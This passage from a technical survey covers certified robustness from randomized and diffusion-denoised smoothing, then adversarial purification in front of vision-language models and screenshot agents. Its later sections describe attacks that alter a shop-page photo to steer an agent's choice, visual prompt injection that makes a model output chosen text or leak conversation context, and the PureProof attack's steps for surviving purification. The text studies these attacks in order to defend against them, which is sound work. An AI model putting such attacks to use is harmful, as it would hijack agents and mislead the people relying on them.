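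An error at an early stage can reduce the certified radius even when the wrong class gets less than half the votes. Suppose that at σ = 1.0 the votes are 45% for "wolf" and 40% for "dog", so the system moves on to σ = 0.25, where 99% of votes are for "dog". The second vote alone would certify a radius of 0.58. But an attacker could push "wolf" above one half at the first stage, and the proof rules this out only for perturbations up to 1.0 · Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.45), or 0.13. The final radius is the smaller of the two, 0.13.

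Jeong and Shin therefore fine-tune the diffusion model to reconstruct an image consistently when the original is recoverable and to produce varied images when it is not. In one experiment, their methods raised accuracy on unaltered images from 30.6% to 72.5%, and certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from 12.6% to 14.1%.

On ImageNet, the dual randomized smoothing of Sun and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 60.6% at radius 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0 and 33.6% at 1.5. They report gains of 8.6% and 17.1% over Jeong and Shin's method at the first two radii, but these are relative gains, equal to about five and seven percentage points. At radius 2.0, their accuracy was lower than Jeong and Shin's, at 17.0% compared with 25.2%.

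In the same test, plain diffusion denoised smoothing with σ = 0.5 did better than both at the smaller radii, with certified accuracy of 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, but it cannot certify anything at radius 2.0. Choosing σ for each image gives one classifier useful certificates over a wider range of radii, but lowers its accuracy at any particular radius.

Sun and colleagues took 22.6 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 samples on an RTX 4090, compared with 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing and an average of 20.2 seconds for Jeong and Shin's method. Jeong and Shin's method takes 42.2 seconds for images that need all three noise levels.

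### Guidance with a guarantee

GDMP uses the input to guide purification but has no guarantee. Shpilevskiy and colleagues found a way to certify this kind of guidance. They start from pure noise, use the input only as a guide, and track how much the result can reveal about the input.

The accounting comes from differential privacy, a theory about hiding individual records in published data. Suppose that changing the input moves the result of step t by at most a_t, and that the step then adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of s_t. The change is a_t/s_t standard deviations long. Over many steps, the squares of these ratios add up, and the guarantee is the same as for ordinary smoothing if

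sum over steps of (a_t / s_t)² ≤ ( ‖δ‖ / σ )²

Once the guidance has used up this budget, the defense stops looking at the input and finishes the image without it.

The results so far are inconclusive. At σ = 1.5 with five votes, 46.8% of the 250 ImageNet images had a correct, provable majority, compared with 45.6% for DensePure, a difference of three images. A version that finished with one denoising step and no voting reached 44.8% with far less computation. The budget may also contain an error, since the printed algorithm sets it to 1/σ but the proof requires 1/σ². The two values are equal at σ = 1.0. If the code follows the printed version, however, the defense uses too much of the input at σ = 1.5 and 2.0, the two settings where it does best relative to the single-step method.

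A diffusion model trained with class labels could also replace the classifier. The defense would add noise to the image, run the network once with each possible label, and choose the label that gives the most accurate prediction of the noise. Smoothing can certify this classifier like any other, but each vote takes one network run per class, or 1,000 runs on ImageNet.

### Certificates without a diffusion model

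Three methods from 2026 avoid the cost of denoising, but two of them also give up part of the guarantee.

In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) use a pretrained network to turn each image into a list of features. They fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and assign an image to the class whose Gaussian best fits its features. Simple geometry gives the distance the features can move before the label changes. Dividing that distance by the network's local Lipschitz constant, the most the network can stretch a small change to the image, gives a certified radius in pixel values.

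They report 78.2% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, well above the fine-tuned ViT's 65.5%, and 45.7% on ImageNet at radius 1.0. But they estimate the Lipschitz constant with CLEVER, a statistical method that doesn't give an upper bound. If the estimate is too low, the computed radius is too large, so these figures are not guaranteed.

Their timings also may not be directly comparable. They measured 2.7 minutes per ImageNet image for their method, 25.6 for diffusion denoised smoothing and 36.5 for DensePure. DensePure repeats several denoising steps for every vote, so it should take many times as long as diffusion denoised smoothing, which uses one step. The two methods probably ran with different settings.

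In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace the noisy copies with a calculation. They approximate the network near the image with a linear function, calculate how Gaussian noise would spread its outputs, and sample from a simple distribution with a similar spread. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image takes 0.7 seconds, and the reported accuracy at radius 0.5 is 81.1%.

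The same paper gives strong reason to doubt that number. When a network trained in the same way, without noise, was smoothed using actual noisy copies, it classified only 8.4% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, no better than guessing among ten classes. The linear approximation is accurate for small changes, but noise with σ = 0.5 typically has a length of about 28 on a CIFAR-10 image. The certificate therefore describes the approximation, and the real smoothed network behaves very differently.

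In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) give a full proof of robustness without sampling. They build a network entirely from operations that cannot increase the distance between two inputs, such as rotations, shifts and absolute values. A small change to the image can then change the output scores only by a limited amount, so the winning label's lead gives a certified radius after a single run.

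The restriction lowers accuracy considerably. With two billion parameters, LipNeXt certifies 22.4% of ImageNet images at radius 1.0 and classifies only 41.0% correctly without an attack. On CIFAR-10, its best model certifies 55.8% of images at a radius of 108/255 (about 0.42), while the fine-tuned ViT with a diffusion denoiser certifies 65.5% at the larger radius of 0.5. LipNeXt's CIFAR-10 result also relies on diffusion models, which generated extra training images.

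Hu and colleagues argue that smoothing is unsuitable for critical uses because each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and that lowering this chance takes many more samples. But when 100,000 votes are unanimous, the chance can be lowered to one in a million without more samples, and the certified radius shrinks by only about 5%. Their objection to the running time is stronger, since even the single-step diffusion method took Zhang and colleagues more than nine minutes per ImageNet certificate.

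### The best certified accuracies

The next table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet at equal radii. It leaves out the two methods whose radii are based on estimates or approximations. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best classifiers trained for smoothing, up to 2022 | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
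| Diffusion denoised smoothing | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| DensePure | – | 67.0% | – | 42.2% | – |
| DiffSmooth | – | – | 53.0% | – | – |
| Dual randomized smoothing | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% | – |
| LipNeXt | – | 22.4% | – | – | – |

Among these methods, DensePure has the highest accuracy at radii 1.0 and 2.0, and DiffSmooth at 1.5. The papers used different classifiers, test images and sample counts, so gaps of a few points mean little. The first two rows also show the accuracy at the best noise level for each radius, so no single classifier achieves all the results in either row, whereas dual randomized smoothing covers its four radii with one system.

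On CIFAR-10, diffusion denoised smoothing with a fine-tuned ViT has the highest certified accuracy at radii 0.25 (79.3%) and 0.5 (65.5%). A classifier trained for smoothing without a denoiser is best at 0.75 (52.4%), and DiffSmooth is best at 1.0 (43.6%).

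## What the certificates cover and what they leave out

A certificate from denoised smoothing applies to one input, one smoothed classifier and one ℓ2 radius. The label can't change within that radius unless sampling error made the radius too large, which has a probability of at most 0.1%. Changing the denoiser, the base classifier or the noise level σ creates a new smoothed classifier, and the old certificates don't apply to it.

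A certificate guarantees that the label is stable, but the label may still be wrong. If the classifier calls a wolf a dog on 99% of noisy copies, certification returns "dog" with the same radius it would give a correct label. Certified accuracy excludes these errors because the true labels of test images are known. For a new image, the defender gets a label and a radius but doesn't know whether the label is right.

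The image a classifier receives may already contain an attack. Its certificate is still useful, because it covers every image within the certified radius, which may include the original. If the received image has a radius of 0.7 and the attacker moved it by 0.5, the original is inside the radius and gets the same label, so the attack didn't change the prediction. An attack can shorten the radius by at most the size of the perturbation, apart from sampling error.

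### Deployment with fewer copies

Certificates apply to an ideal classifier that votes over infinitely many noisy copies of the input. A deployed system uses a finite number, such as 100, which would take about six seconds per ImageNet image at the speed Zhang and colleagues measured.

A vote over a small number of noisy copies can fail even inside the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can push the vote so close to an even split that the prediction procedure usually abstains. For example, if an image has a certified radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.25, about 97.7% of its noisy copies get the winning label. In the worst case the proof allows, a perturbation of length 0.49 lowers this share to 51.6%. The ideal classifier still returns the right label, but with 100 copies and an error rate of 0.001, the procedure needs 67 votes for one of two competing labels, so it abstains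 more than 99% of the time. A plain majority vote that never abstains would be wrong more than a third of the time.

The defender can allow for this by claiming a smaller radius. If at least 77% of the noisy copies get the winning label, a prediction from 100 copies returns that label about 99% of the time. Requiring 77% takes 0.74σ off the radius, which leaves about 0.31 in the example.

Carlini and colleagues mention using as few as ten copies in the vote for ordinary predictions. With ten copies and an error rate of 0.001, Cohen and colleagues' test would always abstain, because a fair coin gives ten identical results about once in 500 tries, more often than the allowed once in 1,000. Voting with ten copies therefore requires a higher error rate or a plain majority vote.

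The theorem also doesn't cover an attacker who knows the noise in advance, which can happen if the defender reuses the same noise for every query and that noise leaks.

### Radii in pixel values

An ℓ2 radius limits the total length of the change, so an attacker who spreads the change evenly over more values can change each one less. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a radius of 1.0, within which an attacker could change one value by 255 brightness steps, 100 values by 25 each or 1,000 values by 8 each.

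An ℓ2 radius covers an ℓ∞ budget equal to the radius divided by the square root of the number of values in the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a 224-by-224 ImageNet image has 150,528.

| Certified ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ budget covered, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ budget covered, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.2/255 | 0.16/255 |
| 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.33/255 |
| 1.0 | 4.6/255 | 0.66/255 |
| 2.0 | 9.2/255 | 1.3/255 |
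| 3.0 | 13.8/255 | 2.0/255 |

In an ordinary image file, brightness values change in whole steps. On ImageNet, a radius of 0.5 covers one-step changes to at most about 16,000 values, or 11% of those in the image.

Covering the usual ℓ∞ budgets requires much larger certified ℓ2 radii. A perturbation of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, and one of 4/255 on ImageNet can have a length of 6.09. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, certifying those radii requires a noise level σ of at least 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on ImageNet. On ImageNet, a σ of 1.0 already reduced the accuracy of Carlini and colleagues' classifier on unaltered images to 60.0%.

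Certificates can cover small ℓ∞ budgets on small images. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, certified 62.6% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 by converting ℓ2 radii. The best method in their comparison that didn't use this conversion certified 54.0%. Carlini and colleagues' fine-tuned Wide-ResNet, which used no outside data, certifies 63.8% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and therefore at least 63.8% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255.

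### DiffPure with a majority vote is a smoothed classifier

DiffPure begins by adding Gaussian noise to the input, and everything it does afterward depends only on the noisy image and fresh random numbers. Its noising formula can be rewritten as

x(t*) = √α · ( x + √((1−α)/α) · noise )

At Nie and colleagues' usual CIFAR-10 setting of t* = 0.1, α is about 0.896 with the standard noise schedule. The noise then has a standard deviation of 0.34 on the model's scale from −1 to 1, or 0.17 on the scale from 0 to 1. Contrast reduction, denoising and classification together form a base classifier, and Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to it because the theorem holds for any deterministic or random function. If DiffPure purifies many copies and takes a majority vote, it is a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.17.

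It therefore has a small certified radius. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the radius is about 0.65, which covers an ℓ∞ perturbation of about 3/255. With the 128 votes Kassis and colleagues used, it is at most 0.28, and with ten it is practically zero. At the ImageNet setting of t* = 0.15, σ is 0.26 and the radius with 100,000 votes is at most 0.99.

A perturbation of 8/255 can be 2.7 times as long as the largest CIFAR-10 radius, so the successful attacks on DiffPure's majority vote don't contradict the theorem. To contradict it, a perturbation shorter than the radius would have to change the ideal vote's label.

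For DiffPure to certify a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.17, about 99.8% of an image's purified copies must get the winning label. Wang, Fu and colleagues found that all ten purifications gave the right label for 76.56% of unattacked CIFAR-10 images. An image that meets the 99.8% requirement would get the right label in all ten purifications about 98% of the time, so DiffPure could certify at most roughly 78% of the images at this radius.

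The same theorem gives a weaker guarantee for a single purification. If DiffPure labels an image correctly 99% of the time, a perturbation of length 0.25 can reduce that probability to 80% at worst. For a perturbation of length 1.74, the guaranteed minimum is practically zero.

### Guidance and filtering

The argument fails if the purifier also uses the original input as guidance. The proof compares one fixed function at two centers, the clean image and the attacked one. With guidance, the function changes when the image changes.

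Suppose a purifier ignores the noisy copy and returns the input unchanged. All votes agree, so the usual formula gives the largest possible radius, even though the classifier has no protection. GDMP, MimicDiffusion and NADD all use the input during denoising, so this theorem does not certify any of them. Shpilevskiy and colleagues' guided method needed a separate proof.

Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, make the same distinction between random processing after the Gaussian draw, which preserves the certificate, and a filter that changes with the input, which needs its own analysis. They also found a problem with fixed filters, such as a rule that discards noisy copies on which the classifier is unsure.

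Suppose the system's filter discards nine out of ten copies, and 90% of the rest get the same label. Then only 9% of all copies pass the filter and get that label. The theorem applies to the 9%, but a careless implementation would put 90% into the formula. The share of copies that pass the filter can also change as the attacker perturbs the image.

Khilji and colleagues give a one-dimensional example with noise of σ = 1. The filter keeps only noisy points below −1, which get label 0, and those above 1, which get label 1. At an input of −0.1, 57.6% of the remaining votes are for label 0. Computing the radius from these votes alone gives 0.19, but the label changes at zero, only 0.1 away. They also found label changes inside the radii computed for a published confidence filter.

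Their repair leaves the classifier unchanged and counts discarded copies in the total. In the example, 18.4% of all copies pass the filter and get label 0, and 13.6% pass and get label 1. These shares give a radius of exactly 0.1. The formula that leaves discarded copies out of the total is safe when the set of points the filter keeps is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

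### Limits in high dimensions

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might give similarly natural guarantees in other norms. Several papers from 2020 showed that this doesn't work well for ℓ∞.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) considers noise drawn independently from the same distribution, with standard deviation σ, for each of the d values in an image. Its argument uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of those values. The noise in that sum has a standard deviation of σ√d. An attacker who adds ε to every value moves the sum by εd, which is ε√d/σ standard deviations. To keep this number fixed as d grows, ε must shrink in proportion to σ/√d.

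Changing the shape of the noise doesn't help much, because the sum of many independent values is close to Gaussian. If the top two labels have probabilities of 99% and 1%, Gaussian noise certifies an ℓ∞ radius of 2.33σ/√d. Kumar and colleagues' general upper bound for independent noise is 7.07σ/√d, about three times as large.

Blum and colleagues drop the assumption of independence. They show that any noise distribution that protects every possible base classifier must look almost the same after any permitted shift. This is hardest at the corners of the ℓ∞ ball, where a perturbation moves every value by ε and has an ℓ2 length of ε√d. At least d/2 mutually perpendicular perturbations have lengths of this order. The noise has to be wide in all of their directions, so its variance must grow in proportion to d for at least 99% of the values.

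With Gaussian noise and 99% of the votes going to the top class, certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires a σ of about 0.75. Certifying 4/255 on ImageNet requires a σ of about 2.6, more than two and a half times the range from black to white. Blum and colleagues conclude that dividing an ℓ2 radius by √d is almost the best that smoothing can do for ℓ∞.

Whether an image can tolerate that much noise depends on its content as well as its size. Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 48 and 64, and raised σ in proportion. Certified accuracy at a given ℓ∞ radius stayed about the same because the enlarged images tolerated more noise. The limit is a problem when the number of pixel values grows faster than the image's tolerance for noise.

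Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, prove more broadly that the ℓ∞ radius can be no larger than a constant divided by √d, even when the noise distribution varies with the input. They assume only that smoothing leaves clearly different images distinguishable and that the certificate uses only label probabilities. Hayes (2020), in *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees*, likewise extends smoothing to any ℓp norm and finds that the radius vanishes as p increases.

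These results don't rule out all ℓ∞ certificates. Methods that analyze a network's weights use more information than label probabilities, and smoothing could too. Yang and colleagues cite a version of smoothing that measures additional statistics of the base classifier, but it is 100 times slower. Blum and colleagues suggest reducing the number of dimensions before smoothing.

The certified ℓ2 radius doesn't shrink with the dimension d if σ and the vote shares stay the same. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) interprets an upper bound containing the factor 5/√d as showing that the radius shrinks. But the bound multiplies this factor by the radius of a ball that holds a given share of the noise. For Gaussian noise, the ball's radius is about σ√d, so the bound stays at about 5σ as d grows.

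### Rounding errors

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. After rounding, adding noise to two different images produces slightly different sets of possible results. A base classifier could in principle use the last digits of a noisy image to identify which of the two it came from, and the overlap between the two noise distributions would then no longer protect the classifier.

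Floating-point rounding can make a smoothing certificate false. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, Voráček and Hein (2022) constructed an example in which smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example exists at a distance of 0.8, and they extended the construction to produce false certificates on CIFAR-10. Their repair works for images with whole-number brightness values and samples the noise so that rounding can't reveal the original image. It runs at nearly the same speed as standard smoothing. For the image classifiers they tested, it gave radii very similar to the usual ones, so rounding seems to have little effect on typical results.

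Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked certificates for linear classifiers and neural networks by searching for rounding errors near the edge of the certified radius. In the easier of their two settings, the attack succeeded on up to 23% of images for a linear MNIST classifier and 15% for a neural network. They fix the problem with interval arithmetic, which replaces each computed number with a range guaranteed to contain the exact value.

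### Rotations, colors and patches

Many changes that leave an object recognizable are far outside any ℓ2 radius certified so far. Brightening every value of an ImageNet image by a tenth of the full range changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 39. Changing a 50-by-50-pixel patch, only 5% of the image, by half the range in each color channel gives a distance of 43, more than 14 times the largest radius in the ImageNet results. Rotating an image slightly also changes many values at once, especially along edges.

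DiffPure, which offers no certificates, has a related weakness. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that diffusion models are sensitive to color and that their method can't defend against color-related corruptions.

To certify against these changes, the defender adds a different kind of randomness. For brightness, the defender can add the same random amount to every value. Two brightness shifts in a row add up to one shift as long as no value reaches black or white, so Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to the size of the shift. With a standard deviation of 0.1 and 99% of the votes, the theorem certifies shifts of up to 0.23. On ImageNet, a shift of 0.23 has an ℓ2 length of 90, but the certificate covers no other change of that length.

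Rotations are harder because rotating a digital image means estimating new pixel values, so rotating it twice doesn't give exactly the same image as rotating it once by the combined angle. A valid certificate has to include a bound on the resulting error. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) includes such a bound and certifies 30.4% accuracy on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction.

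To certify predictions against patches, Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, showed the classifier one narrow band of the image at a time and took a vote over all positions of the band. The band has 32 possible positions in a CIFAR-10 image. If it is four pixels wide and the patch is five, the patch can appear in at most eight of them. An attacker can move at most eight votes from the winner to a rival, so the prediction cannot change if the winner leads by more than 16 votes. This certificate needs no random samples. The method certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 images against 5-by-5 patches.

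Other noise distributions suit other norms. Against ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all absolute changes, Yang and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at radius 1.0 with uniform noise, compared with 40% for the best earlier method. Each of these certificates covers only its own kind of change, so an attack that combines a rotation with small pixel changes falls outside the guarantee unless the proof covers both together.

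### Are the radii too small to matter?

Kassis and colleagues argue that certificates for diffusion defenses hold only for small ℓ2 perturbations, need thousands of samples per input, and don't cover changes that exceed the radius but are still invisible to people. They therefore didn't attack certified defenses.

The objection about size is strong for ImageNet. A perturbation of radius 0.5, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by less than one brightness step. Even at radius 3.0, the usual ℓ2 budget for attacks, the highest certified accuracy in Carlini and colleagues' comparison is 23.4%. The objection is much weaker for ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, where the usual budget of 0.5 is often enough to defeat an undefended classifier, and Carlini and colleagues certify 65.5% of the test images at that radius.

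The amount of sampling required depends on what the defender needs. Measuring certified accuracy on a test set takes thousands of copies per image, but only has to be done once for each version of the system. Everyday predictions can use about 100 copies, fewer than the 128 in Kassis and colleagues' majority vote, if the defender accepts some abstentions and a smaller radius. Certifying every incoming image is still too slow for most uses.

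The main argument for certificates is that later attacks can't overturn them. Hu and colleagues warn that models that look robust today may fall to stronger attacks, as DiffPure did. A better attack can't lower Carlini and colleagues' 65.5%, which could be too high only because of a mistake in the implementation, such as the rounding problem, or bad luck in the sampling.

A certificate's permanence is most useful to a defender whose attackers are limited to small ℓ2 changes. Many attackers have no such limit, and a smooth change in lighting can look normal even when its ℓ2 size is many times the certified radius. Smoothed classifiers may still resist some of these changes, since an attack beyond the radius doesn't always succeed. Running the low-frequency attack on denoised smoothing, which uses heavier noise and larger votes, would measure how far that resistance extends.

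## Purification in front of vision-language models and agents

Most tests of purifiers use a classifier that assigns one label to a small photograph. A vision-language model takes an image and a written request and answers in words. Developers use these models to build agents that read a screenshot and decide what to click. Screenshots are much larger than the usual test images, and the right answer can depend on a few letters or one small picture. The attacker often controls only part of the page, such as the photo in a seller's own listing.

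In November 2026, *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* tested purifiers under these conditions. Its main agent runs on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model. In one task, from the TextVQA dataset, the agent answers questions about text in photographs. In the other, it has to find a named product on a 960-by-540-pixel shop page with five product cards. The attacker alters the photo on one of the wrong cards to make the agent choose it.

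The ℓ∞ budget on shop pages is 64/255, a quarter of the brightness range and eight times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. People can see changes of this size, but two annotators identified the altered products at least as accurately as the unaltered ones. The budget rules out the simplest fraud, uploading a photo of a different product, which no purifier could correct.

### Resizing and tiling

The study's diffusion model works on images of 256 by 256 pixels, and earlier purifiers shrink the whole input to that size. On a shop page, this reduces each product photo from 176 by 176 pixels to about 47 by 83, and small lettering can become unreadable before the purifier adds any noise. The alternative is to cut the full-resolution input into overlapping 256-pixel tiles (15 for a shop page), purify each tile and blend the edges.

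Without an attack, a four-step purifier lowered accuracy on 250 TextVQA questions by 35.7 points with resizing and 4.0 points with tiling. On 1,000 other questions, the corresponding drops were 41.5 and 5.9 points.

Some of the difference comes from how the agent combines several random purifications. Each defense used the rule that gave it the best clean accuracy, which was to take the most common of 20 answers for tiling and of eight for resizing. When the tiled version instead averaged the scores from four purifications, it lost 10.8 points of clean accuracy, still far less than resizing lost. But taking the most common of 20 answers is slow. One purification of a TextVQA image takes 1.41 seconds on an H100, so 20 take about 28 seconds if they run one after another.

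Whether tiling causes only a small drop in score also depends on the model. With the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, tiling lowered the TextVQA score by about 26.5 points, and resizing lowered it by 58.8.

Leaving unimportant parts of the image unpurified doesn't preserve accuracy. When the study purified only the product photos, accuracy fell about as much as when it purified the whole page. Attacks were also more effective on the important parts of the image. On TextVQA, an attack that changed only the strokes of the letters succeeded on 25 of 50 images, while changing an equal area elsewhere succeeded on one of 21.

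### Three ways to set the noise

The study compared three recent purifiers that use the input or the model's response to it to decide how much noise to add.

Divide-and-Conquer adds more noise to the parts of the page that seem to most influence the protected model. It builds an attention map from the activations in the model's image encoder and marks the 15% of the page with the highest values. The marked region gets noise up to level 0.4 and the rest up to 0.2, on the same scale as DiffPure's t*. The original version takes 200 denoising steps. The study's four-step version starts its steps at noise levels 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and adds noise to the unmarked region again before each of the first three steps.

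SSNI, the sample-specific method described earlier, uses the diffusion model's score to estimate how far an image is from typical clean images, and adds more noise to images that are farther away. In this study, it set a separate noise level for each tile.

DiffCAP, from *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025), adds noise to an image a little at a time and compares the image encoder's representations of successive noisy versions. When these are similar enough, it stops adding noise and starts denoising, on the assumption that the attack has lost its effect. According to *we are making large ai models you can trust*, an announcement by the Swedish research institute RISE, DiffCAP takes about one second per image and remains effective even against attackers who know the defense.

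### Attackers who do not know the defense

In the first shop-page tests, the attackers knew the agent's model but not the purifier. They prepared eight perturbations for each page, five of them smooth. For the other three, they averaged over random JPEG compression, resizing, noise and blur so that the perturbations would survive the processing that websites apply to uploaded photos.

Against these three hardened perturbations, the four-step purifier kept accuracy at 85.0% on 60 pages, and it lowered accuracy on clean pages by 3.0 points. The study compared it with simple transformations (JPEG compression, coarser brightness steps and added noise), each at a setting that lowered clean accuracy by no more than the purifier did. The best of them kept accuracy at 40.0%, which is hardly better than no defense, since the undefended agent chose the attacker's product on 37 of the 60 pages and so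 was right on at most 38.3%. On 273 other pages, with all eight perturbations, accuracy was 83.2% with the purifier and 44.0% with the best simple transformation.

But the attackers had prepared for these low-compute transformations and not for a diffusion model. In a test on TextVQA at 8/255, JPEG compression at quality 20 kept 70.6% accuracy when the attacks had been hardened only against qualities from 60 to 95. Adding one attack hardened against qualities down to 10 lowered accuracy to 58.5%. Part of the purifier's 45-point lead on shop pages may therefore come from the attackers not having prepared for it.

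Stronger compression also narrows the gap. JPEG at quality 10 kept 68.3% on shop pages, although its clean cost was 7.5 points.

### Why one global noise level did as well

Divide-and-Conquer's accuracy under attack was 87.5% with its attention mask and 84.2% without it, a difference within sampling error. On the 273 other pages, the difference was 1.6 points. The mask covers 15% of the page, while the five product photos fill about 30%, so it can't cover every place an attacker might use. Extending the mask to the whole page lowered clean accuracy by 8.5 points and accuracy under attack to 80.8%.

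SSNI kept 56.7% accuracy under attack, while a fixed noise level of 0.175, which gave the same clean accuracy, kept 75.0%. SSNI's noise-level estimates were too low because the smooth perturbations looked like ordinary image content. On the tiles covering the attacked photo, the estimated level was about 0.078 before the attack and rose by less than 0.001 after it.

SSNI's estimates contained some useful information. Its average noise level on attacked pages was 0.048, and using that level everywhere kept only 33.3%. SSNI therefore seems to have added more noise where it was needed, but still too little.

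DiffCAP kept 30.0%, about the same as the undefended agent, which chose the attacker's product on 43 of 60 pages under all eight perturbations. Four other versions of its stopping rule gave between 28.3% and 35.0%. A faulty reimplementation is unlikely to explain the low score, because the study's version reproduced DiffCAP's published accuracy on ordinary photographs. DiffCAP also did much better against small perturbations. On TextVQA at 8/255, it kept 60.6%, compared with 22.8% without a defense, 84.7% for SSNI and 87.6% for the four-step purifier.

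### Attackers who know the defense

The study then gave the attacker full knowledge of each defense. The attack made 60 updates per page, averaging two random runs for each update. It used exact gradients through all the denoising steps and used BPDA only for JPEG. The table shows accuracy on shop pages at 64/255. The SSNI and DiffCAP rows cover only 20 pages, so their figures are very rough.

| Defense | Clean cost, points | Attacker unaware | Attacker aware |
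|---|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer, four steps | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Same, with noise up to 0.3 outside the mask | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| Fixed noise level of 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added Gaussian noise, 16/255 | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| SSNI | 2.5 | 45.0% | 30.0% |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 | 25.0% | 10.0% |

The four-step purifier lost 30.0 points and JPEG lost 31.7, so the purifier's lead over JPEG barely changed. DiffCAP's 10.0% result conflicts with RISE's claim about informed attackers, at least for perturbations this large.

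The purifiers' accuracy figures are upper bounds, and 60 updates were too few for at least one of them. In a check on 20 pages, continuing to 180 updates and restarting the attack once lowered the fixed-level purifier's accuracy by another 15 points. The four-step purifier lost only 2.5 points, but it started the check at 97.5%, far above its 57.5% on all 60 pages, so the check is weak evidence about the pages where the attack works. The check didn't cover the version with more noise outside the mask, which had the best result, 80.8%.

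### Prompt injection and damaged text

An attacker can also use an image to make a vision-language model produce a chosen text, such as a false statement or private information from the conversation, which is called visual prompt injection. *Localize and Neutralize* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, May 2026) tested DiffPure against it on three open models. One family of attacks succeeded between 90.5% and 99.6% of the time without a defense, depending on the model, and 0% of the time with DiffPure.

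DiffPure also stopped every attack in a second family, even when the attacker could change the pixels without limit. In these attacks, the image has to make the model output an exact string or repeat its context, so a small disturbance can be enough to break them. A blocked injection doesn't mean that the model described the image correctly, and these attackers had not adapted their images to DiffPure.

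However, purification made the models worse at reading. In one example, a model adding the prices of two bottles of wine gave the correct total of $249.98 for the original image, but $233.98 after DiffPure had distorted the digits. In another, the fourth step in a set of drawing instructions was to draw a nose, but after purification the model answered "draw a picture". On MM-Vet, a general test of vision-language models, DiffPure lowered scores most for reading text. The DiffCAP paper had reported a similar problem with another model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose TextVQA accuracy fell from 37.1% to 20.9% with DiffPure.

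Zhang, Ma and colleagues propose a defense that needs less computation. The model divides an image into pieces called tokens, and the defense removes the 5% with the most influence on the model's first output. With this defense, the first family of attacks had average success rates of at most 1.64%. One model's MM-Vet score fell from 62.3 to 56.8, although the researchers say the defense causes virtually no loss of ability.

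Another approach is to train the vision-language model to tolerate what purification leaves behind. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that after 50 to 150 steps of noising, the remaining differences in pixel values had a roughly Gaussian distribution, especially for large perturbations. The test compares how often each value occurs but not where it occurs in the image, so it doesn't establish that only harmless noise remains. Adversarial patterns can also have a Gaussian distribution, as they did in Liu and colleagues' retraining method.

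### PureProof

*PureProof* (2026) is an attack designed to survive purification when the attacker has no access to the purifier or the vision-language model. The attacker chooses a target text and generates a picture of it with a public image generator. The attack then changes a different image, by at most 16/255 in ℓ∞ norm, until its purified version resembles the target picture according to a set of public image encoders.

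For each of 100 updates, the attack does the following:

1. It adds noise to the current image, up to a random step between 1 and 150, and estimates the clean image with a single run of a diffusion model.
2. It measures how similar this estimate is to the target picture.
3. It adds fresh noise to the estimate three times and averages the similarity of these copies to the target.
4. It denoises another noisy copy of the estimate and penalizes any difference between the two estimates.
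5. It combines these measures into one loss and changes the image with PGD.

Using one denoising step instead of the full chain cut the time per update from 44.7 to 1.8 seconds, according to PaperNotes' research summary *PureProof*. The copies with fresh noise contributed most to the attack's success, probably because using them favors perturbations that work for many random draws.

The next table gives attack success rates for two purifiers. The LM purifier searches for an image to which the diffusion model assigns a high likelihood. An attack hits the target if the vision-language model gives the attacker's intended description, and misleads the model if the answer is at least partly wrong. GPT-4 judged the answers.

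| Model and purifier | Hits the target | Misleads at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, DiffPure | 12.3% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-VL, DiffPure | 13.3% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-VL, LM | 25.6% | 81.4% |
| GPT-5, DiffPure | 11.0% | 77.0% |
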